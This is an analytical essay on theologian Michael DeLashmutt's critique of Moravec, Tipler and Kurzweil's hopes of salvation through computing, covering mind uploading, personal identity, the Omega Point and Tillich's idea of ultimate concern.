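# Michael DeLashmutt's theological objections to salvation through computing

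## The 2006 article and the futures it criticises

In the late twentieth century, a few scientists and engineers predicted that computing would end death. People would move their minds from their bodies into machines, which would spread through space. In the boldest version, the machines would one day bring back everyone who had ever lived. In *A Better Life Through Information Technology*, the theologian Michael W. DeLashmutt (2006) criticised three of these writers: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He read all three as offering salvation, and objected to both the kind of salvation they offered and its source.

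DeLashmutt's article came out in June 2006 in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. He was then a teaching fellow at King's College, Aberdeen, and was finishing a doctorate at the University of Glasgow. He had read an earlier version to the Philosophy of Religion Group of the American Academy of Religion in Philadelphia on 19 November 2005. His thesis, *Sketches Towards a Theology of Technology* (2006), covers the same ground at greater length. It discusses the three men in the same order, after chapters on the philosophy of technology, artificial intelligence and cyborg fiction.

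DeLashmutt wrote the article because he thought academic theologians had given these writers "surprisingly little critical reflection". This is hard to believe in Tipler's case. Tipler had set out his theory in *Zygon* itself in 1989, answering questions that the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg had put to scientists, and the journal ran a symposium on his book in 1995. The astronomer York (1995), in *Something to Offend Everyone*, enjoyed the book and expected some Christians to see it as an attack on their faith. Pannenberg (1995) compared Tipler's venture to breaking a taboo. An overview on the website Counterbalance mentions further replies, and the philosopher Graham Oppy, in *Colonising the Galaxies*, points to Mary Midgley's 1992 critique. It was probably rarer to consider Tipler alongside Moravec and Kurzweil and ask what all three hoped for.

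### The terms

Eschatology is teaching about death, resurrection, and the final destiny of persons and the world. DeLashmutt finds an eschatology in all three writers. To explain how engineers came to have one, he borrows from the German-American theologian Paul Tillich. Tillich defined religion as ultimate concern, meaning whatever a person takes with unconditional seriousness, so someone who never prays may still have a religion.

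Techno-theology is DeLashmutt's term for resting religious hopes, such as victory over death, on technology. He contrasts it with a theology of technology, in which people start from a faith they already hold and ask what a given technology means within that faith and whether they ought to use it. In the thesis he judges techno-theology "inauthentic" because a theology should point to the transcendent, which lies beyond the finite world, and techno-theology points only to the immanent, which lies within that world and within reach of finite means. This test assumes that something transcendent exists, so failing it will not trouble a reader who doubts that.

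Posthumanism has several meanings, including a critique of Humanist philosophy, but DeLashmutt is mostly concerned with the belief that humans will use technology to become, or to produce, the next stage of evolution. The scientists who hold this belief write what he calls speculative science. They take the future of discovery as their main subject, project present technology into that future, and place their hope in it.

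DeLashmutt distinguishes speculative science from science fiction. A novelist openly invents a future and looks back from it, so that the reader sees the present as strange and open to criticism, while a speculative scientist looks ahead from the present and offers an informed guess. He also distinguishes it from thought experiments, which nobody has to believe in. No physicist thinks that Schrödinger's cat, alive and dead at once, ever existed. DeLashmutt suggests that a speculative scientist might answer that quantum mechanics is still incomplete and that such cats could exist one day.

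In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec tells readers that they may treat his proposals for moving a mind into a machine as thought experiments, but he himself considers them real and highly desirable possibilities.

### Moravec's mind children

Moravec worked at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University and published *Mind Children* in 1988. His essay *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) is adapted from the book. He begins with evolution, which took billions of years to produce nervous systems that learn. Learning is faster than genetic change, and culture is faster still. Machines now share in the process, and he tries to estimate when they will catch up with us. He uses programs that detect edges and motion in television images to estimate that the retina does the work of a billion computer instructions a second. He multiplies this by ten thousand to get ten trillion for the whole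 brain. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. He expected the software to come largely from robotics, as engineers added abilities to robots a few at a time, much as evolution had added them to animals.

Moravec calls these robots mind children, but he does not want humans to be mere spectators. He thinks genetic engineering would not help much, since a creature of protein and slow neurons would be only "a second-rate kind of robot". Transplanting a brain into a robot body would leave the brain as limited as before. He therefore concludes that the mind must be moved out of the brain.

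In the operation he describes, a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates that tissue. The patient presses a button to let the program stand in for the tissue, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down a layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one. The program can then run a thousand times faster, be sent by laser, and be backed up.

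DeLashmutt reports all this fairly, including Moravec's assumption that a person survives wherever the right pattern does, but he is less reliable on the motive. Drawing on a magazine interview, he says Moravec's primary reason is the mismatch between our Stone Age brains and modern life. In the essay, however, Moravec worries that long life will lose much of its point if we spend it listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. This is closer to curiosity and wounded pride than to dread of death. Moravec also doesn't expect the individual to stay intact. He expects minds to trade memories until most of what anyone remembers happened to somebody else, and identity to lose its present meaning. That passage counts against the charge that he simply wants to prolong the self.

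### Tipler's Omega Point

Tipler, of Tulane University, is the strangest of the three and the one whom DeLashmutt summarises least well. Tipler, in *The Physics of Immortality*, his book of 1994, announces at the start of the preface that theology is a branch of physics. The *Zygon* paper is a shorter way into the theory. There Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, asks what it would take for life to last forever. He defines a living being as anything that codes information which natural selection preserves, and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, which is to say, that can pass for human in conversation. Life lasts forever if three conditions hold:

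- Information processing continues along at least one path through spacetime right up to the end of time.
- The total amount processed, in the region that can communicate with that path, is infinite.
- The amount stored can grow without limit. A machine with a fixed memory would sooner or later start repeating its thoughts.

The energy needed to store information depends on the temperature. Tipler therefore requires that the integral of P/T over all future time be infinite, where P is the power used for computing and T is the temperature. A universe that expands forever can meet this requirement because it cools as it grows. But life in it has to spread over ever larger volumes, and the stretching of light means that sending a signal from one side to the other eventually requires an impossible amount of energy. Tipler concludes that the universe must be closed, meaning finite in space and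 bound to collapse. A collapsing universe has only a finite amount of clock time left, but it shrinks at different rates in different directions, and the resulting temperature differences supply enough energy for infinitely many thoughts. Tipler measures how long a being has lived by its thoughts rather than by clock time.

All histories must end in a single point if communication is never to fail. Tipler calls it the Omega Point, after the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. As the universe approaches it, life fills the whole of space, controls all the energy and stores unlimited information, which is why Tipler speaks of omnipresence, omnipotence and omniscience. Light from everyone who ever lived also converges there, and the Omega Point can use that record to simulate the dead so exactly that they live again. If the record is too faint, the Omega Point can instead simulate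 every human being that DNA could code, with every possible memory, and the actual dead will be among them. Tipler called himself an atheist in a note to this paper, and thought it premature to accept the theory without experimental evidence.

In Tipler's scheme, intelligence lives off the energy of the collapsing universe, as York had described in *Zygon* eleven years earlier, but DeLashmutt calls the collapse the greatest obstacle to immortality. Tipler also describes the Omega Point as a person, both immanent in the universe and transcendent to it, who decides whether the dead will rise. Our own species dies out before the Omega Point is reached. DeLashmutt nevertheless treats the Omega Point as a mere boundary of space and time, and Tipler's God as humanity grown powerful. The philosopher John Leslie, reviewing *The Physics of Immortality* in the London Review of Books, reported that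 the Omega Point "will deserve the name 'God'". DeLashmutt could reply, with good reason, that a boundary point in a theory of spacetime is not transcendent in any sense that matters to a Christian, but he does not tell his readers that Tipler calls the Omega Point transcendent.

Tipler also does not fit neatly into the definition of speculative science, because he does more than extend a present trend. He assumes that life can last forever, infers from this what physics must be like now, and makes predictions that observers can test.

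Evidence has turned against Tipler's prediction that the universe will collapse. In the late 1990s astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space that pushes things apart. *Entropy and Eschatology* points out that if the constant is large enough, even a closed universe may expand forever. *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis* concludes that intelligent life could not then survive indefinitely. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, agrees that endless acceleration would make his theory false. He proposes that our descendants will stop it by converting matter into energy through a process that would also cancel the cosmological constant, while other civilisations do the same in regions we can never reach. His theory therefore now depends on intelligent life to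 bring about the collapse it first predicted. In an interview with Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, he called his error about when the acceleration would occur the worst mistake of his life, but still maintained that the universe ends in a final singularity. DeLashmutt allows that one could criticise all three writers on technical grounds, but he moves on to the theology without pursuing this objection.

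### Kurzweil's singularity

Kurzweil was an inventor before he took up forecasting, and his many inventions include a machine that reads print aloud. DeLashmutt grants that Kurzweil is "no crackpot". In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expects computers to move from the desk into the eye and then into the brain, until people become software.

Kurzweil (2001) explains the reasoning behind the forecast more clearly in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he defines the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history. He expects researchers to scan the brain layer by layer and copy its design, and people eventually to move their own thinking onto faster hardware. He predicts that most intelligence will then be nonbiological. He insists that the civilisation will still be human, since its machines will derive from human design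 and humans will have merged with them.

DeLashmutt says that Kurzweil bases "the entirety of his speculative science" on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. (He also misnames Gordon Moore as Graham.) This claim about Kurzweil is wrong. In the essay DeLashmutt cites, Kurzweil expects Moore's Law to end by 2019. He plots 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and finds that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year when he wrote the essay. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Each improved quickly and then levelled off, and another took over. He expects three-dimensional circuits to come next, and finds similar curves in DNA sequencing, computer memory and communications.

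He adds a small mathematical model. He assumes that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. Computing power then grows exponentially, and if spending on computers also grows exponentially, the rate of growth itself rises. The assumption about how knowledge grows is the model's weak point. If each new discovery takes more computing than the last, growth slows, and this could happen in the twenty-first century even though the trend held in the twentieth.

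DeLashmutt's criticism therefore needs correcting but doesn't fail entirely, because Kurzweil still trusts that a new technology will appear whenever an old one reaches its limits. Four past transitions of this kind are some evidence for that, but they don't guarantee another. DeLashmutt would have made a stronger case against faith in progress by criticising this assumption.

DeLashmutt also wrongly says that progress accelerates to infinity at the singularity. Kurzweil says that growth rates remain finite and only look infinite to people as they are now. DeLashmutt also wrongly attributes to Kurzweil the argument that because we need to overcome death, our technology must be able to do it. In the essay, Kurzweil argues from his graphs, whose reliability is a separate question.

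### A change of mind

DeLashmutt admits that he first assumed these writers' main fault was reducing the human being, with all that is spiritual, bodily and social in a life, to a pattern that a machine could decode and run elsewhere. As his research went on, he decided that the more pressing theological problem was the religious weight they gave to technology, which had become for them a vehicle of ultimate concern. He rejects the view that the mind is a program even when its holder expects nothing from it, but someone who also promises the program eternal life is competing with the church.

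This shift also makes DeLashmutt's slips matter less. If these writers are wrong about where to place their hope, it matters little whether Kurzweil extrapolates from transistors or from the whole history of computing, though it matters rather more whether Tipler's God is transcendent.

In the article, DeLashmutt keeps the old objection to reducing persons to information and raises it first, while he is still describing Moravec and Tipler. He then objects that technology has replaced God as the ground of hope, and lists three errors under this objection. His last objection is that postponing death, even for a very long time, does not defeat it. He draws here on Paul's letters and on Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor whom the Nazis executed in 1945.

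## The objection to treating a person as information

DeLashmutt never sets out his charge of reductionism in one place. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Moravec and Tipler hold that a pattern of information makes a person who she is, and that she survives wherever the pattern does.
2. If they are right, her body, her surroundings and her community are no part of who she is.
3. But a human being is spiritual, material and social.
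4. Therefore the pattern is not the person.

DeLashmutt supports the first step by quoting Moravec and Tipler. Moravec wrote that he continues if the process in his head and body continues, and that "the rest is mere jelly." Tipler considered a person to be a program that passes the Turing test, and held that "the pattern is what's important, not the substrate".

The second step is a shaky inference. Moravec claimed that a person would feel the same in a computer as in a body, and DeLashmutt concludes that for Moravec, body, world and community don't affect anyone's experience. But Moravec denied only that the material carrying the process matters. A program that feels the same when it receives the same inputs may feel quite different when the inputs change, so warmth, hunger and company can matter to it as much as they do to us.

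DeLashmutt doesn't argue for the third step in his *Zygon* article. He takes it for granted that no pattern could include a person's spiritual, bodily and social life. Later he writes that we can dismiss Moravec's optimism philosophically, but he doesn't say how. He had argued against comparing minds to computers in the fifth chapter of his thesis, but he didn't include that argument in the article.

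Whether the fourth step follows depends on what "material" means. It could mean that a human being needs a body of some kind, which Moravec can accept as long as any suitable body will do. It could also mean that a person needs the very body she was born with. That claim would refute Moravec, but DeLashmutt doesn't argue for it, and a Christian who believes in the resurrection of the dead would have to word it carefully.

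### Cybernetic totalism

DeLashmutt traces the mistake to a wider habit of mind that he calls cybernetic totalism, a phrase from a 2000 *Wired* essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In the thesis he defines it as the view that computing gives us the best understanding of self and world. In the article he adds that things come to seem more real once a computer has represented them. His clearest example is Tipler, who defines life as information processing and can therefore model it. DeLashmutt observes that modeling a thing gives us the impression that we know it better and can control it.

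The name is awkward because DeLashmutt admires cybernetics and blames artificial intelligence. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described cybernetics as the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. According to DeLashmutt, people in this field describe how feedback works, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room, and they remember that the observer is part of the system. Wiener thought that machines able to learn and reproduce would weaken the belief that humans are unique, and with it the belief that God creates in a way nothing else can. But he never suggested that anyone should worship a computer, and he urged his colleagues to be humble.

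DeLashmutt argues that AI researchers build a computational model of thinking and then treat the model as thinking itself. He takes Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as typical. His main evidence is Minsky's *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), a textbook on what machines can compute. *The Society of Mind* (1986), which he cites in a note for its computational model of consciousness, would have supported his argument better.

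The contrast between the two men doesn't help DeLashmutt on the question of what a person is, because Wiener himself thought that people are patterns. In a passage that Brain Pickings (2018) reprinted, he wrote, "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves." He added that a pattern is a message. Someone can hold this view without expecting computers to explain everything, let alone to save anyone. She could also think that computing explains everything and still believe that a copy of her would be another person. DeLashmutt treats the two beliefs as one error, but they need separate arguments.

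Grouping Moravec with Minsky is also odd, because Moravec seems to have thought that the world makes a difference to a mind. In his 1989 essay, he complained that traditional AI programs have no knowledge of their subjects. His example was a medical diagnosis program that would probably prescribe an antibiotic if given the symptoms of a faulty car. He put his own hopes in robotics, whose machines have to see and move in the real world.

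### One file, two machines

Suppose a clinic scans a woman called Marta. The scan destroys her brain, and the clinic runs the resulting file on two machines, each with its own robot body. Two people wake up. Each remembers Marta's childhood and expects to go home to her husband.

If the pattern makes the person, both of them are Marta and should therefore be the same person as each other, but by lunchtime they clearly are not.

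In 1986 Moravec discussed a similar case, in which a machine takes a traveller apart and transmits her description to two receivers. He compared the traveller to the sentence "I am not jelly", which is one message however many books contain it, and which lasts until the last copy is gone. By this reasoning, two fresh copies of Marta are one person. If the clinic destroys one immediately, everything she might have done or thought is still possible, but if it lets both live for a year and then destroys one, it has murdered a unique human being. Moravec saw no sharp line between these cases, and compared the problem to deciding when a fetus becomes a person.

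This answer is better than DeLashmutt's readers would guess, but it requires Moravec to give up the idea that two people are always either the same or different. He also defined a person as a pattern and a process. A process takes time, but the two Martas are certainly one person only for an instant too short for either to have a thought. He could instead say that both women carry on Marta's life although neither is the other. That claim is weaker than his original one, though it may be all anyone should want from survival.

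On a bodily view, Marta died in the scanner and the clinic has made two new people who remember her life. This view is most persuasive if the scan does no harm, because Marta then gets up from the chair and meets her copies, and it would be strange to tell her that she is now in three places. Moravec dismissed readers' fear of being left behind in the old body, adding "please dispose of properly". By his own rule, disposing of the original is harmless only for the first moment and becomes murder once she has lived on for a while.

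Moravec also made the bodily view too easy to dismiss by taking it to define a person as the matter in her body. No living body keeps the same matter for long. A defender would do better to say that Marta is an organism, which gradually replaces its matter while staying alive. She would then survive this normal replacement but not the scanner. Whether she would survive Moravec's robot surgeon is less clear, because the surgeon also works gradually. DeLashmutt says only that Moravec's future "raises a serious question" about identity, and he does not discuss copies.

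### Minds without bodies

DeLashmutt borrows a warning against fantasies of "disembodied immortality" from the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles. The word "disembodied" doesn't fit Moravec's uploaded humans, who get robot bodies in a style and colour of their choice. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec asked whether such a person would be a mind without a body, and answered, "Not quite." People in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after twelve hours, so he thought a human mind would always need a body, real or simulated. He estimated that storing the brain would take less than 10^15 bits, and storing the body and its surroundings a thousand times as much. On these figures, nearly all of an uploaded person's file would describe the body and world that DeLashmutt accuses him of discarding. A critic can still object that a simulated body is only more information in the file.

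The word does fit what Moravec expected to happen next. He compared a human with a simulated body in a world of computer minds to a deep-sea diver plodding among dolphins. To compete, the human would first give up the simulated body and the parts of her mind that interpret the senses, and then replace her ways of thinking. The resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". So Moravec agreed that a human being needs a body, but he did not insist on remaining human. In the 1986 essay he had gone further and wondered, without answering, whether a person who existed only as mathematics would need hardware to feel anything. These passages would have supported DeLashmutt's objection better than the one about jelly.

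### What Christians say about the soul

DeLashmutt concedes that much Christian theology has relied on a dualism of body and soul to explain how people survive death, just as Moravec relies on a dualism of body and mind. Moravec assumes that thought is entirely physical, but he acknowledges that his view has "clear dualistic implications", since a mind that can move between machines is somewhat independent of all of them. An essay in The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest trapping a soul in a doll. The charge of dualism fits Tipler less well, because he assumed that personality dies with the brain, which leaves no soul to survive until the Omega Point.

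DeLashmutt's concession weakens his objection considerably, because if dualism is the fault, some of the church's own teachers share it. In *Is There Life After Death?*, the Dutch biochemist and Anglican priest Sjoerd Bonting notes that Tertullian, writing around 200, treated the body as merely the soul's instrument. But Bonting also finds a unity of body and mind in Paul and the first three gospels, so DeLashmutt could reply that the dualists strayed from scripture.

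That reply removes the separate soul but keeps the pattern. Tipler claimed Wolfhart Pannenberg as an ally because Pannenberg held that God, too, keeps a person's identity. DeLashmutt checked this reading and admits that it "may not be that far from the truth". In *Modern Cosmology*, Pannenberg (1997) told a conference at Innsbruck that Christians do not need the difficult path to resurrection through computer-based life, because communion with the risen Christ is enough. He added that life in the universe might still take the course Tipler describes. DeLashmutt quotes this passage, which he takes for private correspondence, and calls it a "veiled endorsement".

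An earlier passage of Pannenberg's lecture, which DeLashmutt does not quote, bears much more closely on what a person is. Pannenberg says there that resurrection requires no continuity of matter, since our bodies exchange their matter throughout life anyway. Citing Thomas Aquinas, he locates identity in "the programme of our bodily existence that is contained in our soul". This is very close to a pattern view. The programme is for a bodily life, but Moravec wanted his uploaded humans to have bodies too. In *Breaking a Taboo*, his earlier review of Tipler's book, Pannenberg (1995) wondered how anyone could retrieve carbon-based creatures in a universe no longer fit for them. He admitted that Christians have a parallel problem, because they expect the dead to be the same people and yet completely transformed.

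Bonting objected to Pannenberg welcoming Tipler's ideas. He argued that science deals only with this world and theology only with what transcends it, so Tipler's scientific language cannot describe what theology studies. Pannenberg replied that theologians who followed this rule would have little to tell the world, even though Christians hope for the renewal of the whole cosmos. The rule is also hard to keep, since Bonting himself argues from natural selection in *Is There Life After Death?* that death is not an evil in the theological sense.

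DeLashmutt sides with Pannenberg against Bonting but doesn't follow Pannenberg on Tipler, because he thinks Tipler treats technology as if it had a fixed essence and so falls into cybernetic totalism. He may be right, but this objection doesn't address what Pannenberg says about persons. A reader can reject everything Tipler wrote about computers without rejecting Pannenberg's idea of a programme in the soul.

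John Polkinghorne, an English physicist who became an Anglican priest, held an even plainer version of this view. Although Counterbalance lists him among the critics of Tipler's reductionist assumptions, he thought of the soul as the pattern that a body's matter forms. He believed that this pattern dissolves at death, but that God remembers it and will embody it again in a new creation.

Resurrection still differs from restoring a person from a scan. A scanner might miss something, but God forgets nothing. God also changes the people he restores. Pannenberg expects a judgement that burns away whatever cannot last in God's presence. Susannah Ticciati, in *Resurrection of the Dead*, discusses whether resurrection restores an original perfection or brings about a new creation that exceeds it. A clinic that returned Marta exactly as she was on Tuesday would do neither. Christians also trust God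 to make only one Marta, although the pattern would allow two.

These differences concern who restores her and for what purpose. They don't allow Polkinghorne to reject the clinic's copy on the ground that Marta was never a pattern. A believer might answer that God's act settles which embodied pattern is Marta. This would preserve the contrast with Moravec, but the contrast would then depend on God's role, and DeLashmutt's complaint about reducing people to information would add little to it.

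### Thin and thick accounts of being human

In *Theology After Intelligence*, a talk on 3 September 2025, DeLashmutt returned to the objection with chatbots in mind. He recalled a meeting of seminary deans in 2022 at which a colleague had ChatGPT write them a poem. It was clever and a little funny, and some of the deans shifted in their chairs because it seemed to be addressed to them.

DeLashmutt now criticises what he calls "thin anthropologies", accounts that reduce humanity to intelligence, autonomy or productivity. AI challenges these accounts because, if being human simply means thinking, a machine that imitates thinking seems to be human. He sees the same problem when people describe the brain as a computer or memory as storage.

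DeLashmutt draws a fuller account of the person from the Hebrew scriptures, where a human being is *nephesh*, animated dust, with body and spirit woven together. He takes from Orthodox theology the idea that people exist in relation to one another, as Father, Son and Spirit do, and from Pannenberg the view that openness to others, rather than inward consciousness, defines a human being. He also draws on Rosemary Radford Ruether for embodiment and ecology, on Delores Williams for the ways Black women survived oppression, and on Ada María Isasi-Díaz for solidarity.

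This supplies much of the content that DeLashmutt's third step lacked in 2006, but it answers a different question. Pannenberg uses openness to others to explain what kind of creature Marta is, and the programme in the soul to explain what makes the risen Marta the same woman. He could hold both views without contradiction. The thick account may therefore be true without refuting Moravec's claim about copies. DeLashmutt does not discuss copies in the 2025 talk.

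DeLashmutt's argument is stronger against the thin accounts of what makes someone human. An account on which people with advanced dementia barely count as human was already hard to defend before chatbots existed. But AI also challenges accounts based on relationship. The poem unsettled the deans because it felt personal, and DeLashmutt expects people to turn to chatbots for pastoral care at three in the morning. He explains what they will miss in terms of the body, describing someone who sits at a bedside and shares the silence.

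## The objection to technology as a rival to Christian hope

DeLashmutt objects that Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil expect from machines what only God can give. He would still object if Moravec were right that a person is a pattern of information, so his objection doesn't depend on a theory of personal identity. He does have to explain how people come to expect salvation from a machine.

### How a tool becomes an object of faith

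DeLashmutt starts from a view of technology that makes it seem an unlikely source of eternal life. In his view, a technology is a tool that extends what people can do while remaining separate from them. It has no hidden essence and is neither good nor evil. Its inventors and users give it its purpose, and they are responsible for what it does.

To explain why people look to technology for hope, DeLashmutt borrows a distinction from the Anglican theologian F. W. Dillistone. A sign points to one thing and needs no interpretation, like a road sign giving the distance to Glasgow. A symbol, such as the bread and wine of communion, is open to interpretation, and people keep finding meaning in it. Dillistone thought that symbols lose their power in a technological world, where people rely less on religion to explain the cosmos and no longer see earthly things as copies of perfect forms. DeLashmutt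 groups technologies with signs because a machine points only to the effect its designer intended.

A sign can start to work as a symbol when people use it ambiguously. DeLashmutt thinks the trouble with machines begins when people confuse effect with affect. A machine's effect is what it does to things, while its affect is what it does to the people watching, whose wonder can make them forget who built the machine or who is running it. In an example he takes from Tillich, awe is a proper response to a great ship or an aircraft if it includes the people behind the machine. Those who feel awe only at the machine are merely praising the creation.

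Wonder then turns into myth as people stop asking which human need a computer serves and who governs its use, and start telling stories in which computers satisfy their deepest hopes.

This is a believable account of how a crowd might come to adore a gadget, but it doesn't fit the three writers DeLashmutt discusses well. Moravec builds robots and calls them our children, and Kurzweil, as DeLashmutt himself reports, regards technology as part of what makes us human, so neither has forgotten that people make technology. DeLashmutt could reply that they admire the makers too much, and he says something close to this about Tipler, whose God he takes to be humanity grown powerful. But then their fault is ordinary human pride, which the distinction between effect and affect does little to explain.

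### The three errors

At the end of the *Zygon* article, DeLashmutt lists three errors in speculative science:

1. It is certain that information technology will be able to bring about the future it describes.
2. It accepts the myth of technological progress uncritically.
3. It treats technology as something that can bear ultimate concern.

He repeats the list in *Immanence for Transcendence*, a companion article in the journal *GOLEM*, but rewords the last error. In *Zygon* the error is to think that technology "can facilitate ultimate concern". In *GOLEM* it is to think that technology is "an appropriate focus" for that concern. The *GOLEM* wording is better. On Tillich's definition, people can take almost anything with unconditional seriousness, and DeLashmutt has just argued that these writers take technology that way. Technology can therefore be an object of ultimate concern, so their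 mistake must be to think it an appropriate one.

The *GOLEM* article also traces the history of the belief in progress. Modern people hoped for utopia from technological development, socialist revolution or empire. DeLashmutt thinks that most of these hopes have collapsed, but that posthumanism is one that survived, with immortality added. *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (Tirosh-Samuelson, 2012) gives this history some support. Transhumanism is the movement to improve human beings radically through technology, and Tirosh-Samuelson names the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal among its inspirations. Both belonged to the Communist Party, and Bernal expected a "mechanical man" to break with organic evolution. This shared ancestry with communism suggests that people held these hopes before they attached them to computers, though it doesn't make a forecast false.

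DeLashmutt's main example of misplaced ultimate concern is the argument from need that he wrongly attributes to Kurzweil. In DeLashmutt's version, the size of the medical and life-extension industries shows that people hate death, so they will inevitably look for a final technical solution, and technology must be able to supply one. DeLashmutt compares this to the cosmological argument, which reasons from the existence of the world to a God who caused it.

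People will probably keep looking for a way to defeat death, but that doesn't show that one exists, just as centuries of alchemy didn't show that a furnace could turn lead into gold. Someone who thought it did would be trusting technology to provide, much as a believer trusts God. Kurzweil would be a very good example for DeLashmutt if he had reasoned this way, but in the sentence DeLashmutt quotes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he only predicts that humans and their computers will be able to "change the nature of mortality". The argument from need is also awkward for a Christian to mock, because C. S. Lewis argued that a desire nothing on earth could satisfy made it probable that there was another world that would satisfy it.

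A remark Kurzweil made at Washington National Cathedral in November 2001 supports the charge much better. He called freeing the mind from its physical limits the necessary next step in evolution, and added that "the purpose of life—and of our lives—is to evolve." This gives human life a purpose and makes technology the means of achieving it. DeLashmutt quotes the remark but could have drawn far more from it.

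### God's action and human control

The *GOLEM* article opens with two passages about the end of death. In one, the scientist Tom Stonier expects humanity to evolve into a collective intelligence and achieve "the final conquest of death and loneliness". The other is from the Book of Revelation, where God comes to live among people, wipes away their tears and puts an end to death. DeLashmutt thinks the difference is that Christians leave the outcome to a God who controls history, while posthumanists rely on human technology. He concludes that posthumanists have turned eschatology into a technology, something people can control and no longer find mysterious.

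The word "control" fits poorly with what some of these writers expect. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave the singularity its name, described it in 1993 as a runaway "beyond any hope of control", although Kurzweil promises that our mortality "will be in our own hands". In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, whose bestselling books told evangelical Christians that Jesus would soon take believers up into the air. A person waiting for the event Vinge describes is in much the same position as Lindsey's readers, because she can prepare for it, for example with the careful diet Kurzweil recommends, but cannot steer it.

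Evolution, rather than human control, may therefore be what replaces God in this hope, as Tirosh-Samuelson suggests. This correction helps DeLashmutt's case. Christians trust a God who they believe loves them, but nobody has a comparable reason to trust evolution, since most species that have ever evolved are now extinct.

The other half of the contrast is also oversimplified, because some Christians believe that people share the work with God. Cole-Turner quotes the evangelical writer Rob Bell, who thinks God made human beings as partners in taking the world somewhere. The nineteenth-century Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov went much further. According to Tirosh-Samuelson, he wanted all humanity to unite in raising the dead by scientific means, and believed that God had assigned us the task. His hope rested on both God and technology. DeLashmutt excludes such a hope when he says that Christians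 expect resurrection only through "a radical breaking through of divine activity". That is a legitimate view, but it is one side of a dispute among Christians.

### The test of authenticity

In *GOLEM*, DeLashmutt takes the test of authenticity from his thesis and bases it on Tillich's definition of religion. If religion is ultimate concern, we can judge a theology by whether it points beyond itself to "the unconditioned absolute", something that depends on nothing else. Techno-theology fails this test because it answers the problem of finite life with more finite things. Even the eternity Tipler describes would be a finite existence that never stopped.

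DeLashmutt is open about the faith behind this test. He says that he applies it from "a Tillichian perspective and a creedal Christian hermeneutic", meaning that he reads the world through the creeds. For readers who share them, the circularity isn't a problem. A pastor could use the test to show a parishioner what she would lose by putting her hope in uploading, but Kurzweil can ask why it matters that his hope fails the test.

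DeLashmutt himself asks what practical difference it makes if a theology fails to point beyond itself, and answers that the depth of a theology affects how people live. This is the most promising idea in either article, because an unbeliever could check it. He claims, for example, that people who look to nothing beyond technology will take their standard of what is good from technology. He offers no evidence that this happens, and appeals instead to the sayings in Matthew and Luke about serving God and mammon. People need some other standard to avoid this danger, but it could be justice or the happiness of their children instead of God.

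Tillich is also hard to reconcile with the creeds. He rejected the idea of God as a being who intervenes to alter events, but DeLashmutt's account of resurrection depends on such intervention. In *The Desire to Upload* (2023), Villegas concludes that the real conflict between Christian theology and transhumanism is over supernaturalism, or how far God intervenes in history. He thinks transhumanists can find common ground with Christians who are naturalists. Such Christians might meet Tillich's standard without meeting DeLashmutt's creedal one.

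A futurist's interest in technology may not be an ultimate concern in Tillich's sense. A woman of seventy might want another fifty years so that she can watch her grandchildren grow up. If a machine could give her those years, she would use it as she now uses her reading glasses, but she would still take the children most seriously. Tillich might insist that she has some ultimate concern, but his definition doesn't imply that it is the machine. DeLashmutt's objection would apply to her only if she began to sacrifice her grandchildren's interests for the extra years.

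Some transhumanists describe their aims modestly. Villegas reports that the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey says repairing the damage of ageing would not prevent death altogether. The philosopher Max More denies that transhumanism has any final goal and describes only endless progress. Villegas disagrees with More and argues that digital immortality is a true endpoint. Even if More is right, his answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because a person can also treat endless progress with unconditional seriousness.

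So DeLashmutt has to make the charge against each thinker separately. It fits what Kurzweil said at the cathedral, but it fits Moravec less well because he expects individual identity to fade. Tipler is reluctant to accept his own theory without evidence, which would be odd if the theory were his ultimate concern.

### The forecasts twenty years on

Of the three errors, only certainty about information technology depends directly on technical forecasts. The belief in progress depends on them in part, since a long run of successes makes it less naive. The objection to treating technology as an ultimate concern does not depend on them, because DeLashmutt would have the same reasons for telling people not to worship technology even if mind uploading worked.

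The forecasts have a mixed record. In *The Robot as Person* (2012), DeBaets recalls Moravec's prediction in 2000 that robots would be cleaning and dusting people's houses by 2010. Her own robot vacuumed the floor every few days, but dusting was much harder because the machine would have to move in three dimensions and handle the objects in its way. She complains that Moravec had treated cleaning as one fairly easy job.

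Forecasts about machine intelligence have held up much better. Cole-Turner notes that Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 at the latest. After the progress of 2025 and 2026, that date looks far more sensible than it did when DeLashmutt was writing. Anyone who dismissed these authors on the grounds that computers would never reason well was wrong.

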